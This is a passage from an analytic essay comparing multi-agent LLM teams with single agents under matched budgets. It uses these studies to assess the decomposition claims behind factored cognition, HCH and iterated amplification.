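A later comparison was much closer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, gives a multi-agent setup 86.57% on BrowseComp and the best single agent 83.73%. The team therefore failed on about a sixth fewer questions. Anthropic had corrected both scores after discovering that some solutions relied on leaks. It marked three more of the single agent's answers as wrong, but let the team retry eleven questions, of which it still got eight right. This unequal treatment hardly matters, since three answers change the score by only 0.24 points.

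The small margin doesn't show that teams became less useful between 2025 and 2026. The tests differ, and an agent that already scores 84% has little room to improve. It's also unclear from the two scores how much of the margin comes from coordination and how much from any extra tokens.

### Equal budgets on multi-hop questions

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tried to remove this ambiguity. They gave single agents and teams the same budget of thinking tokens, which are the tokens spent on reasoning, not on the prompt or final answer, and tested them on multi-hop questions. Answering a multi-hop question requires several facts in a row, as in "In what year did the birthplace of this film's director become a city?" The questions came from two public collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, with only four-hop questions taken from MuSiQue.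 The agents had no tools.

The study covered four models from three families: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. It compared a single agent with five kinds of team at budgets from 100 to 10,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all four models and both collections.

| Design | What the agents do | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
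|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One model reasons and answers in one call | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sequential | A planner splits the question into ordered steps, and workers pass results forward | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Subtask-parallel | A planner picks roughly independent parts, and workers solve them at the same time | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Parallel roles | Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic each get the whole question | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
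| Debate | Two workers answer, then criticise each other | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | Several workers answer independently, and a judge picks one answer | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

Most teams did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because that budget is too small for useful reasoning in either design. They report that at every larger budget, the single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. At 10,000 tokens, the three designs that give the whole question to several workers came within 0.6 points of the single agent, while the two that divide the question trailed it by 2.7 and 3.9 points. Dividing these questions appears to have hurt performance more than merely using several agents did.

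Teams scored higher in some cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate reached 47.0% at 5,000 tokens, compared with 41.9% for the single agent. But the single agent closed most of that gap, reaching 45.5%, when the researchers prompted it to identify ambiguities and choose between interpretations before answering.

The budgets were upper limits, and the Gemini models often stopped well short of them. On MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 220 to 290 visible thinking tokens per question as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a sequential team. The team used about twice as many of these tokens but answered 28.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.1% for the single agent.

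Differences in the individual answers may explain this result. Of 1,175 questions, only the single agent got 124 right, and only the team got 72 right. In those 72 cases, the team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities, and was much more likely to mention the right answer. In the 124 cases, the team tended to drift from the question. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final response.

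### A theorem about information

Tran and Kiela also argue that single agents should have an advantage in principle. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, including its earlier reasoning, and M the messages that agents in a team pass to one another. If the team derives M from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula is the data processing inequality, and it means a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises.

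The same holds for the lowest achievable error rate. Whatever rule a team uses to turn its messages into an answer, a single agent with the full context could write the same messages and apply the same rule. So if P(C) is the lowest possible error rate with the full context and P(M) is the lowest with the messages alone, then P(C) ≤ P(M).

The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, but real models overlook facts in the middle of long texts and get distracted by irrelevant ones. Suppose a single agent can effectively use only a degraded version of the context, C′. By the inequality, C is still at least as informative as M, but C′ may be less informative than M, in which case a team could do better.

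Tran and Kiela tested this prediction by damaging the context, using Qwen3 on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced 30% of the context's tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team. At 50% the two were closer, and at 70% the team was clearly better. Masking tokens with a blank symbol produced a similar but weaker reversal. When tokens were deleted instead, the single agent kept a small lead even at the heaviest level, and adding irrelevant sentences only narrowed its lead. Teams thus seem to help most when a model has trouble telling good information from bad.

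But the theorem concerns information and ignores computation, so it shows less about actual models than it might appear to. Suppose the question is which two primes multiply to give a certain 200-digit number. The question fully determines the answer, so a message containing the primes adds no information in this sense, but it saves the reader an enormous amount of computation. Helpers in an amplification tree are useful for the same reason.

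The inequality also applies only if the messages come from material that the single agent has too. When subagents search the web, they read pages that a single agent may never open, so their reports can contain information missing from its context. The theorem therefore fits closed questions without tools much better than it fits Anthropic's Research system.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

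When agents have tools and a wider range of tasks, results at equal budgets favour one side less consistently. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its six benchmarks covered tasks including web browsing, financial analysis, software engineering and planning in a game. Prompts, tools and computing budgets stayed the same.

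In relative terms, the best team result was 80.8% better than the single agent and the worst was 70.0% worse. The best result came from a team with an orchestrator on financial analysis, where workers can often look up a company's revenue, debt and costs separately. In web browsing, the gain was only 9.2%, for agents that communicated directly with one another. In the planning task, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. Kim and colleagues explain that dividing a fixed budget leaves each agent with too little for its own reasoning, because agents also use some of their share to communicate.

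The financial result is the best evidence here that coordination can improve performance in ways that extra tokens don't explain. An 80.8% gain at matched compute is far too large to dismiss as a small effect of prompting, though it is the most favourable of many results.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to make things worse once the single agent's accuracy exceeded 45%, because there was less left to gain and coordination still added overhead. This pattern is rough. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicts the best design for 87% of held-out configurations. The team in the Opus 4.6 comparison beat a single agent that scored 84%, though the team may have had a larger budget.

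A smaller study, *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, August 2026), looked more closely at the division of labour. It used agents to work out value-added tax (VAT) on cross-border sales. Each case requires five decisions: the kind of goods or services, which country's rules apply, the rate, whether there is an exemption, and whether the buyer must account for the tax instead of the seller. A conventional program computed the correct answer to each decision. Santos ran every setup five times on 40 artificial cases, always with the same inexpensive model.

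A single agent got 75.5% of the cases right. Under a fixed program that assigned the decisions and checked the results, one worker got 72.0%, teams of two and three each got 83.0%, and a team of five got 77.0%. The two-worker team used more tokens than the single agent, about 14,600 per case compared with about 11,900.

Before looking at the results, Santos committed to comparing the two-worker team with a single agent that used a similar number of tokens. He gave that agent a longer description of its role, worked examples and an instruction to use a scratchpad. He also committed to reporting that the larger prompt budget could explain the team's advantage if the difference was not statistically significant and its confidence interval included zero.

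The matched single agent reached 76.5%, 6.5 points below the team, but the 95% interval ran from 16.5 points below to 2.5 points above. This favors the team but doesn't establish that it is better. There is also little evidence that token use explains the gap, because 11% more tokens improved the single agent by only one point. A second run with the same prompt gave 76.0%.

A larger study could settle this. Santos estimates that it would take about 90 cases to reliably confirm the larger effects in his data. The same kind of calculation gives about 200 cases for the matched-token effect, which was smaller relative to its spread.

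Giving workers narrower tasks seems to have made the early decisions easier and the final one harder, which may explain why splitting the work can help but further splitting stops helping. Of the single agent's 49 wrong answers, 30 first went wrong at the choice of country. That error disappeared when one worker made the first two decisions and another made the last three. With five workers, 39 of 46 wrong answers first went wrong at the final decision, where one worker had to reconcile records that others had written.

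### Four sources of gain

A team may beat a single agent because it used more tokens, had fresh context windows, made several attempts, or divided the task. Testing each of these explanations requires a separate comparison.

| Source of gain | Comparison that isolates it | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| More tokens | The same single agent with a small and a large budget | 39.0% with 500 thinking tokens and 42.1% with 2,000, in the study by Tran and Kiela |
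| Fresh context windows | An agent that works straight through and one that restarts from its own notes, with equal tokens | A sequential team overtakes a single agent when the text is badly corrupted |
| Repeated attempts | One attempt at the whole task and several, with the same rule for choosing an answer | One VAT worker rises from 72.0% to 88.0% after a forced restart |
| The split itself | The same model, tools, checks and tokens, with only the division of labour changed | One VAT worker gets 72.0% and two get 83.0%, with 29% more tokens |

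Extra tokens help a single agent less and less. In Tran and Kiela's study, the single agent gained 3.1 points when its budget rose from 500 to 2,000 tokens, but only another 0.5 points when it rose to 10,000. Once a single agent gains little from extra tokens, a team might still do better by using tokens differently.

A subagent gets both a fresh context window and only part of the task, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse. An agent that stops, writes notes and continues in an empty window gets only the fresh window. If it could then finish a list that had previously overflowed its window, dividing the work among subagents would have improved only the speed of the answer, not its quality. This is a real possibility for Anthropic's 2025 result, given the 200,000-token limit. Tran and Kiela's corrupted texts are an imperfect substitute for this test, because corruption and length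 are different problems and their sequential team also split the question.

Repeated attempts can help a good deal when something can tell good answers from bad. Toolathlon is a test of 108 office, business and research tasks that require software tools, and a program checks the results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) gives a success rate of 80.6% for one attempt and 87.0% when one success in three attempts is enough. On an earlier version of the test, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) gives 59.9% and 67.6%. These numbers compare one attempt with three and don't measure the effect of dividing a task among agents.

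Without the checker, someone with three answers would not know which to use. Voting can replace it only on questions where the right answer is also the most common one. Even with a checker, repetition has limits. If every task were equally hard for Opus 5 and its attempts failed independently, at least one of three tries would succeed 99.3% of the time (1 − 0.194³). The actual figure is much lower because the model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

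The highest accuracy in Santos's study also came from repetition. In one experiment, he forced a worker's call to time out and let the system recover. When a single worker under the control program had to restart the whole case, it reached 88.0% accuracy, 16 points above its normal result and 5 points above the best team's. It used about 2.9 times its normal number of tokens. Santos attributes this result to several complete drafts passing through the program's checks, which covered format, citations and consistency with reference tables but had no access to the correct answers.

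This finding was exploratory, and the single agent outside the control program gained nothing from the same treatment. Still, comparing a team with a single attempt can mislead, because one agent with 2.9 times the tokens and a few automatic checks may beat a carefully divided team.

The comparison between one and two VAT workers comes closest to isolating the effect of splitting the work, since the control program, model, tools and checks were identical. The difference was 11 points, with an interval from 1 to 21. It was no longer significant after Santos corrected for the number of planned tests, and the two workers used more tokens than the one. Santos also designed the split in advance, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agents could have devised it themselves.

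### Helping "at all" and helping at equal cost

The 2018 proposal allows inefficient teams. Christiano and colleagues write that the collaboration "just needs to help *at all*", so it is enough for ten agents together to do 10% better than one.

Let q(n, b) be the quality of the answer from n copies that may spend b tokens each. The two standards are then

- help at all: q(n, b) > q(1, b)
- help at equal cost: q(n, b) > q(1, nb)

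A team can outperform one of its members and still do worse than a single agent with the whole team's budget. Tran and Kiela's figures allow a rough comparison. Their parallel-roles design divides its budget among four workers, so a total of 2,000 tokens gives each worker 500. That team averaged 39.8%, compared with 39.0% for one agent with 500 tokens and 42.1% for one agent with 2,000. The team did clearly worse than the agent with the same total budget, and its lead of 0.8 points over the agent with 500 tokens may be noise. Debate with two workers on 500 tokens each averaged only 38.8%, so the evidence that a team outperforms even one of its members is weak on these questions.

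The losses in Kim and colleagues' planning task are even weaker evidence against the gain claim. Those teams had to share a fixed budget, whereas amplification can give every copy a full budget. Christiano and colleagues also point out that the copies can work one after another, so tasks with many dependent steps are not ruled out.

A copy of a model that sees useful subanswers will plausibly do better than one that never saw them, but this depends on how well it uses them. A misleading subanswer can make the copy do worse, and the team of model copies in Tran and Kiela's study sometimes had the right answer in its reasoning but failed to give it.

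The low standard makes sense because amplification and orchestrators use their teams at different times. An orchestrator runs the whole team for every query, which is why Anthropic recommends it only for tasks valuable enough to justify the cost. In iterated amplification, the team works during training, and the finished model answers alone. In the 2018 experiments, each training answer took 3 to 10 model calls but was used for about ten training steps, so the computation per question only doubled overall.

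If using extra tokens is acceptable, the case for splitting work among copies is also weaker, because one copy that thinks for longer is an amplifier too. Developers could let X reason for ten minutes, train the next model to give the same answer immediately, and repeat the process with the improved model. As long as ten minutes of thought produce better answers than one minute, each round provides better answers to train on without any division of the work. A gain from extra tokens therefore supports the general idea of amplification but is not evidence for using a team.

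Having one copy think alone leaves out the overseer H. With more time, the copy may become more accurate without learning anything more about H's judgement. Splitting the work among copies might therefore be worth keeping even if it didn't improve accuracy.

### A forecast from 2023

In 2023, Christiano discussed the future of such systems with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Christiano gave a 50% chance that "context-hiding decomposition", the kind that factored cognition relies on, would obviously improve performance by about as much as chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers.

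Habryka was more sceptical. He distinguished decomposition from good prompting. He had been looking for some time for tasks on which handing subproblems to separate processes did better than a good prompt, and knew of none apart from contrived ones. Another participant suggested Voyager, a system of several components that plays Minecraft, and Habryka agreed that it was a good example.

Habryka's remark described the evidence in 2023, and newer results have superseded it. Financial analysis is not a contrived task, and Kim and colleagues kept the prompts and compute equal. But his suspicion about prompting still has some support. In Tran and Kiela's study, a more careful prompt removed most of debate's lead over a single agent.

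Christiano's forecast is harder to score because he did not name a set of tasks. Tran and Kiela's figures give a rough idea of what "comparable to chain of thought" might mean. Their single agent improved by 12.8 points when its thinking budget rose from 100 to 1,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens and above, none of the five teams had a higher average than the single agent with the same budget, so the improvement Christiano described did not appear on multi-hop questions. In financial analysis, an 80.8% improvement is plausibly of that size. The forecast has come true for some tasks that divide well but not for language models in general, which fits the even odds he gave it. Christiano also said he had no strong view on more complex decompositions unless context length was a serious limitation, and that exception has held up well.

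He was more confident that the gap would grow between immediate answers and answers that use chain of thought, tools or decomposition. The results for tools are mixed. On BenchCAD, where a model writes code that reproduces the shape of a machine part, tools raised Opus 4.8's score from 0.277 to 0.521 and Opus 5's from 0.366 to 0.821, according to Anthropic, so the gap nearly doubled. But on GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents, the gap shrank from 7.3 points to 2.1 because the newer model depended less on tools.

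Habryka expected developers to rely more on training whole systems for results and less on elaborate arrangements of separate model calls. Christiano thought such training would make only a marginal difference. Moonshot's Kimi doesn't clearly match either expectation, since its trained orchestrator still delegates to subagents.

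## Can workers who cannot solve a task alone solve it together?

Teams of restricted models have handled documents far larger than any member could read and carried out plans far longer than any member could follow. Both results support the decomposition claim, that a team can split up even tasks far beyond any one worker. But most of these tasks were too large for one worker rather than too hard, and the plan for splitting them usually came from outside the team or from a stronger member. There is much less evidence about teams that must devise their own plan for solving a problem no member understands.

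### Why fan-out is a poor test

An orchestrator can sometimes split a task once into parts that its subagents can each complete, as with the 70 boards of directors. The decomposition claim is instead about tasks whose parts are still too hard for the workers who receive them, so those workers have to split them again, perhaps many times.

Larger runs are a little more informative. Claude Fable 5.2 and its subagents built a prototype operating system in eight days, and no single context window could hold all the work involved. But each subagent ran on a strong model that could probably have written any one component, and one instance with good notes and much more time might have written them all.

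A better experiment restricts the workers until they cannot solve the task alone. To resemble HCH, it must also restrict whoever splits the task, because in HCH that person is another Hugh with the same time limit, whether 15 minutes or a day.

### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve problems in relay. Ben Goldhaber led the experiment with help from Ought, and the idea came from Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both a mathematical idea and a working program (Goldhaber and Evans, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*). The first player saw only the problem. Every ten minutes, a new player took over the notes and code, until someone computed an answer that the website accepted.

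The players started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. This result is better than it sounds because they had little time for each problem. They averaged about seven turns and 72 minutes per problem, over 288 turns in all, and a single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen problems got no more than five turns each. On another, thirteen attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001.

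The longest chain's failure is harder to excuse, because its forty-one players had nearly seven hours between them. They failed on a problem because one wrong line of code mishandled the first digit of each number. The line was still there at the end because finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which nobody could do in ten minutes.

One player later described how much depended on the previous person's notes. Sometimes he opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent his whole turn reading. He made the most progress when someone had left a job he could do without understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This is how factored cognition is supposed to work, but someone else who also had only ten minutes first had to see that the problem needed such a test.

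Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than working alone. They made no rigorous comparison, and they thought players might improve as they developed strategies for dividing the work. In a comment on the post, Goldhaber said the experiment had not been very informative about factored cognition, because the failures might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

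A relay also differs from HCH in that it is a chain, and each player can see the original problem and everything earlier players left. In Ought's 2019 experiments with Mosaic, which Ought describes as a prototype for splitting questions recursively, users worked in a tree and saw only their own part. Goldhaber and Evans acknowledged that if such trees turn out to be important, the relay results will matter less.

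Any experiment with people is also too small to show what a tree of a billion people would do. A failure over a few hundred turns is therefore weak evidence against the decomposition claim, though a success would have been stronger evidence for it.

### An 8B team against a 32B model

Experiments with language models can use many more workers, and researchers can choose how capable each one is. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a team built from a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to a single Qwen3 model with 32 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size.

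The team had an orchestrator and three specialists, which searched the web, wrote and ran code, and read files. The specialists could not talk to one another. A shared memory stored the plan and a short record of each step, and only the orchestrator read from it. The researchers could switch thinking (written-out reasoning) on or off separately for the orchestrator and the specialists.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five tests. GAIA has tasks for a general assistant, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, AIME has competition mathematics problems, MuSiQue has multi-hop questions, and HLE has very hard questions from many academic fields.

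| System | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B alone, with tools and thinking | 21.8 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| 8B team, no thinking | 12.7 | 42.4 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 4.5 |
| 8B team, only specialists think | 15.8 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| 8B team, only orchestrator thinks | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| 8B team, everyone thinks | 24.8 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 15.0 | 4.0 |
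| 32B alone, with tools and thinking | 23.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 6.5 |

When only its orchestrator had thinking enabled, the small team tied with the large model on GAIA, beat it on AIME and came close on GPQA and MuSiQue. These results seem to show weak workers together solving tasks that none of them could solve alone.

The AIME result, however, did not come from delegation. Żywot and colleagues found that with thinking enabled, the orchestrator stopped calling the specialists on AIME and solved the problems itself. On GPQA, its calls fell from 72 to 5. Removing the coding specialist raised the AIME score to 60.0%, while removing the shared memory lowered it to 36.7%. So the gain seems to have come from how the system organised one agent's work.

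The team did delegate on GAIA and MuSiQue, but its scores there should be compared with those of an 8B model working alone. The team with a thinking orchestrator got two more answers right than that model out of 165 on GAIA (1.2 points), and two more out of 200 on MuSiQue. Neither difference is evidence that the team could do anything its members couldn't.

The study is more useful for showing where thinking helps. Thinking raised the team's GAIA score by 10.3 points when only the orchestrator could think, and by 3.1 points when only the specialists could. With a thinking orchestrator, the size of the specialists hardly mattered. The team scored 23.0% with specialists of 1.7 or 8 billion parameters, and 23.6% with specialists of 32 billion. Żywot and colleagues conclude that the planner limits such systems, not the workers that carry out the plan.

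This is awkward for HCH. A company can put its best model at the top of the tree and cheap ones below, but HCH uses copies of Hugh at every level. Hugh gets the same 15 minutes to split the question that a copy at the bottom gets to answer its part, even though the whole tree depends on the first split. If planning is the bottleneck, that limit does the most harm at the top.

Two things weaken this conclusion. First, the orchestrator's size mattered less than whether it could think. With thinking on for all models and 8B specialists, a 32B orchestrator scored 21.2% on GAIA and an 8B orchestrator scored 24.8%. The orchestrator may therefore need more time to think rather than more ability. Second, HCH can supply that time, because Hugh can ask his copies how to split the question before he splits it. One copy could suggest five plans, others could look for flaws in each, and Hugh would only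 have to choose. This helps if questions about planning get easier as they go down the tree, as the other questions must. The study didn't test this, because its specialists only searched, coded and read files.

### Inputs too large for one window

The simplest task that one worker can't do alone is processing a text that doesn't fit into its context window. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store such a text outside the model, as a variable in a programming session. The top-level model, called the root, sees only the text's length and a short prefix. It writes code that searches the text, splits it and calls other model instances on the pieces. The session stores their answers as further variables. A loop of a few lines can start thousands of calls, whereas most orchestrators must write out each instruction.

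The researchers varied the depth of the tree. At depth 0, the root can run code but can't call another model. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths, the instances it calls get their own programming sessions and can call other models too. The root was OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a context window of 272,000 tokens, and the calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
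|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Questions about program code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Counting over a long list (OOLONG) | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Finding pairs in a list (OOLONG-Pairs) | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

The 1,000 documents total 6 to 11 million tokens, up to 40 times what fits in the context window, so GPT-5 couldn't start the task. But most of the improvement appeared at depth 0, where GPT-5 had no helpers. It did well there simply because it could search the documents with code.

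The last two tasks, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, are different. In OOLONG, the model has to sort nearly every line of a list into categories by meaning and then count. Keyword search does this sorting badly. Code alone scored worse than GPT-5 reading the list directly, and helpers added 20 points. OOLONG-Pairs asks for pairs of entries that meet some condition. The list is only 32,000 tokens long and fits easily into the context window, yet GPT-5 alone scored almost zero. The score rose with every extra level, to 76.0 at depth 3. An average run cost less at depth 3 ($0.39) than at depth 0 ($0.69).

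This is the clearest case so far of a deeper tree doing better, although it is based on only 20 questions. The leaf tasks were easy, since any current model can identify whether a question asks for a place or a person, but GPT-5 couldn't keep track of hundreds of these judgements at once. The result supports the decomposition claim for tasks that are hard because they have many parts, but not for tasks that need an idea no worker has.

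Depth didn't help every model. With Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder in all positions, the score on program code fell steadily from 66.0 at depth 0 to 44.0 at depth 3, and the score on OOLONG-Pairs stayed around 20 at every depth. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to programming mistakes, which Qwen3-Coder made often and which its calls then repeated at greater depths. They also had to warn it against making too many calls, because otherwise it made thousands for basic tasks. Much smaller models struggled as the root because they couldn't program well enough. Zhang and colleagues remedied this for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by training it on 1,000 examples of a larger model acting as the root. It didn't need training as a helper, because answering a subquestion is much like answering any other question.

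A further experiment used LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems made of smaller ones that depend on one another. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of them, and 50.6% when it could write programs and call copies of itself. But its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When the researchers added hints about how to break up the problems, the score rose to 32.0% in mathematics, 46.0% in computer science and 65.6% overall. These problems could be split into parts that GPT-5.2 could solve, but it often failed to find the split without help.

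### Teaching a restricted model to split

In those experiments, the root kept its full abilities and only lacked access to the text. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) restricted the root as well. Every agent had a context window of 8,000 tokens, about 6,000 words, and only two tools. One read a chosen part of the document, and the other started a fresh copy of the agent with any instruction the agent wrote.

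Untrained models used these tools poorly. GPT-5.4 and two other models sometimes tried to read the entire document themselves, even when told it wouldn't fit, and sometimes passed the original question to a copy unchanged. Readers of the first HCH post had worried about the second habit. Claude Opus 4.6 understood the problem better but delegated far too much. It spent $300 on a test of 100 questions and counted too many items.

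Sandlund therefore trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on worked examples of good splits. When order doesn't matter, each agent halves its part of the document and passes on the halves, until the pieces are small enough to read. If each final piece is 5,000 tokens, a 320,000-token document takes six rounds of halving and 64 readers. When order matters, each agent reads the next piece, updates a running result and passes the rest of the document to a successor.

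The hard part is deciding what the readers should report. Suppose the question is how many sections of a document have more sentences with a proper name than without one. A section may be split among several readers, so each reader has to report both counts for every section, not just which kind is more common. The root has to realize this before anyone has read the document, and its instruction has to be copied accurately through six levels.

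After training, the restricted team did about as well on long documents as systems with much larger context windows. These are its scores on OOLONG-synth, a version of the counting test where a perfect score is 1.

| Document length in tokens | 10,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained team, 8,000 tokens per agent | 0.606 | 0.535 | 0.561 | 0.464 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5.4, whole document | 0.718 | 0.600 | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.479 |
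| Untrained Qwen, whole document | 0.536 | 0.388 | – | – | – |

Sandlund describes the team as equal to GPT-5.4 above 40,000 tokens, but 30 questions at each length are too few to distinguish equality from a moderate gap in either direction. At 320,000 tokens, the team still scored nearly three times as much as random guessing, though it had seen no document longer than 14,000 tokens in training. On a different test, RULER, it found single facts perfectly at every length, but its score for identifying the most common words fell from 100% to 18%. The model had chosen a way of merging lists that loses information, so the problem was again a bad split of the task.

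This is the closest existing experiment to HCH's rule that everybody is equally restricted. It shows that a root with a tiny window can direct a deep tree, but this root didn't work out how to do so itself. Sandlund chose the strategies, and much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5, generated the examples. He considered letting the model learn from trial and error, but judged that it would rarely find a good split with the computing power he had.

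Iterated amplification allows some teaching of this kind, since H′ learns how to split questions by training on a human's transcripts. But that human must already know how to split them, and using a stronger teacher does not test whether a limited overseer could find the splits.

### A million moves with the plan supplied

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among models about as finely as possible. Its system, MAKER, played Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more. MAKER solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without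 a mistake.

Each worker made one move. It received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned its move and the new position, which went to the next worker. Each worker was a copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model. Several workers attempted each move, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

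If a worker is right with probability p, wrong workers all agree with one another, and an answer needs a lead of k votes, the chance of getting all s moves right is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

Suppose a worker makes one error per thousand moves. Without voting, the chance of making a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. These figures assume that workers' errors are independent.

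Meyerson and colleagues supplied the decomposition by putting the strategy into every prompt and deciding in advance that each step would be one move. They say they set out to test *execution*, which means following a plan, rather than *insight*, which means coming up with one. They add that models given no strategy most often suggest this one. The puzzle is also famous, so a model can remember the plan instead of discovering it, and a model allowed to write programs can solve it in a few lines of code.

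MAKER's workers are much like the dog in Yudkowsky's example, which runs a Turing machine by following a program it doesn't understand. The experiment shows that such work can be extremely reliable, but it doesn't address who writes the program.

The researchers also tried a version in which the workers find the splits themselves. Some workers propose ways to break a task into two simpler ones and combine the results, others vote on the proposals, and this repeats until the pieces are minimal. The researchers call the results on multiplying large numbers "promising", but multiplication is an easy test because every model's training data includes descriptions of the school method. Meyerson and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether there are important problems that can't be split this way, or whose split is too hard to find.

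### Reporting to a meeting and leaving

There may be a deeper reason why good splits are hard to find. Steven Byrnes, who researches the brain and AI safety, pictures a person's understanding as many small routines running side by side. Most do nothing until they recognise something, and then they interrupt. He compares this to a team meeting where you listen quietly until a colleague proposes an idea that you tried last week without success, then speak up and go back to listening. In factored cognition, you present your report at the meeting and leave, so you can't object if the idea comes up an hour later.

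The objection is that nobody can know in advance which piece of knowledge will matter. An orchestrator can ask a subagent for a report on a topic, but it can't ask for a remark that the subagent would think of only after hearing a plan that doesn't exist yet. Byrnes himself is only cautiously pessimistic and thinks the approach is worth trying.

Part of the answer is that the team loses less knowledge than the comparison suggests. Copies share everything they knew before the task began, so any copy that reads a new plan can use that knowledge to criticize it. The team loses only what earlier copies learned during the task. The objection is therefore weak for tasks that rely on existing expertise, but strong for Yudkowsky's example of people who have to learn calculus along the way.

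For knowledge gained during the task, the best reply is to check every new idea against all the earlier reports. The overseer can give each report to a fresh copy, along with the idea, and ask, "Does anything here count against this?" With 1,000 reports, each new idea takes 1,000 calls, but amplification is allowed to be wasteful. If the insight depends on seeing two reports together, the tree can try all 499,500 pairs, which is how a recursive model can handle OOLONG-Pairs. Taking three reports at a time gives 166 million combinations, still within the 1.1 billion people of a ten-level tree, but taking four at a time gives 41 billion, which is too many for that tree.

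A person working alone faces a similar limit. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so they rely on short summaries of what they figured out earlier. For example, an engineer can use a part by knowing what it does, without recalling how it works. If all human understanding is built from such summaries, a team can in principle pass them around. But people often discover the right summaries only after studying a subject for months, and a worker with one day may never find them.

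So the dispute is about how many new things an insight needs at once, and whether a worker can take them in. An experiment in *Cognitive Cells* (Ferreira, 2026) bears on the second part. Ferreira connected many copies of small models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and gave them tasks whose evidence was too large for any one copy's memory. A team's success depended on whether a single copy could pass on several facts in one message. This suggests a threshold of individual ability below which adding workers doesn't help.

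### Shrinking every worker

Current models allow a much better test than people do. A researcher can restrict every instance of a strong model, including the orchestrator, and see whether a deep enough tree of these instances can do what the unrestricted model could.

1. Choose tasks that the unrestricted model solves and that a restricted instance fails even in 100 attempts.
2. Give every instance the same context window of c tokens and the same limit on thinking.
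3. Let the instances split the task themselves, with no hints, down to a maximum depth d.
4. Plot the success rate against d, then repeat with a smaller c.

The amount of compute required is manageable. If each instance can call four others, a tree with five levels below the root has 1,365 instances. At 8,000 tokens each, they use at most 11 million tokens per task.

If the curve keeps rising until it reaches the unrestricted model's level, and does so for smaller and smaller windows, the result supports the decomposition claim. If it flattens early, the workers may have reached an obstruction of the kind Christiano described, or they may be splitting the task badly. To find out which, the researcher can repeat the run with a split written by an expert. If the curve then rises, the task can be divided but the workers couldn't see how, as happened to GPT-5.2 in mathematics. To test whether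 the tree is needed, the researcher can give a single restricted worker the same total number of tokens and have it restart many times from its own notes.

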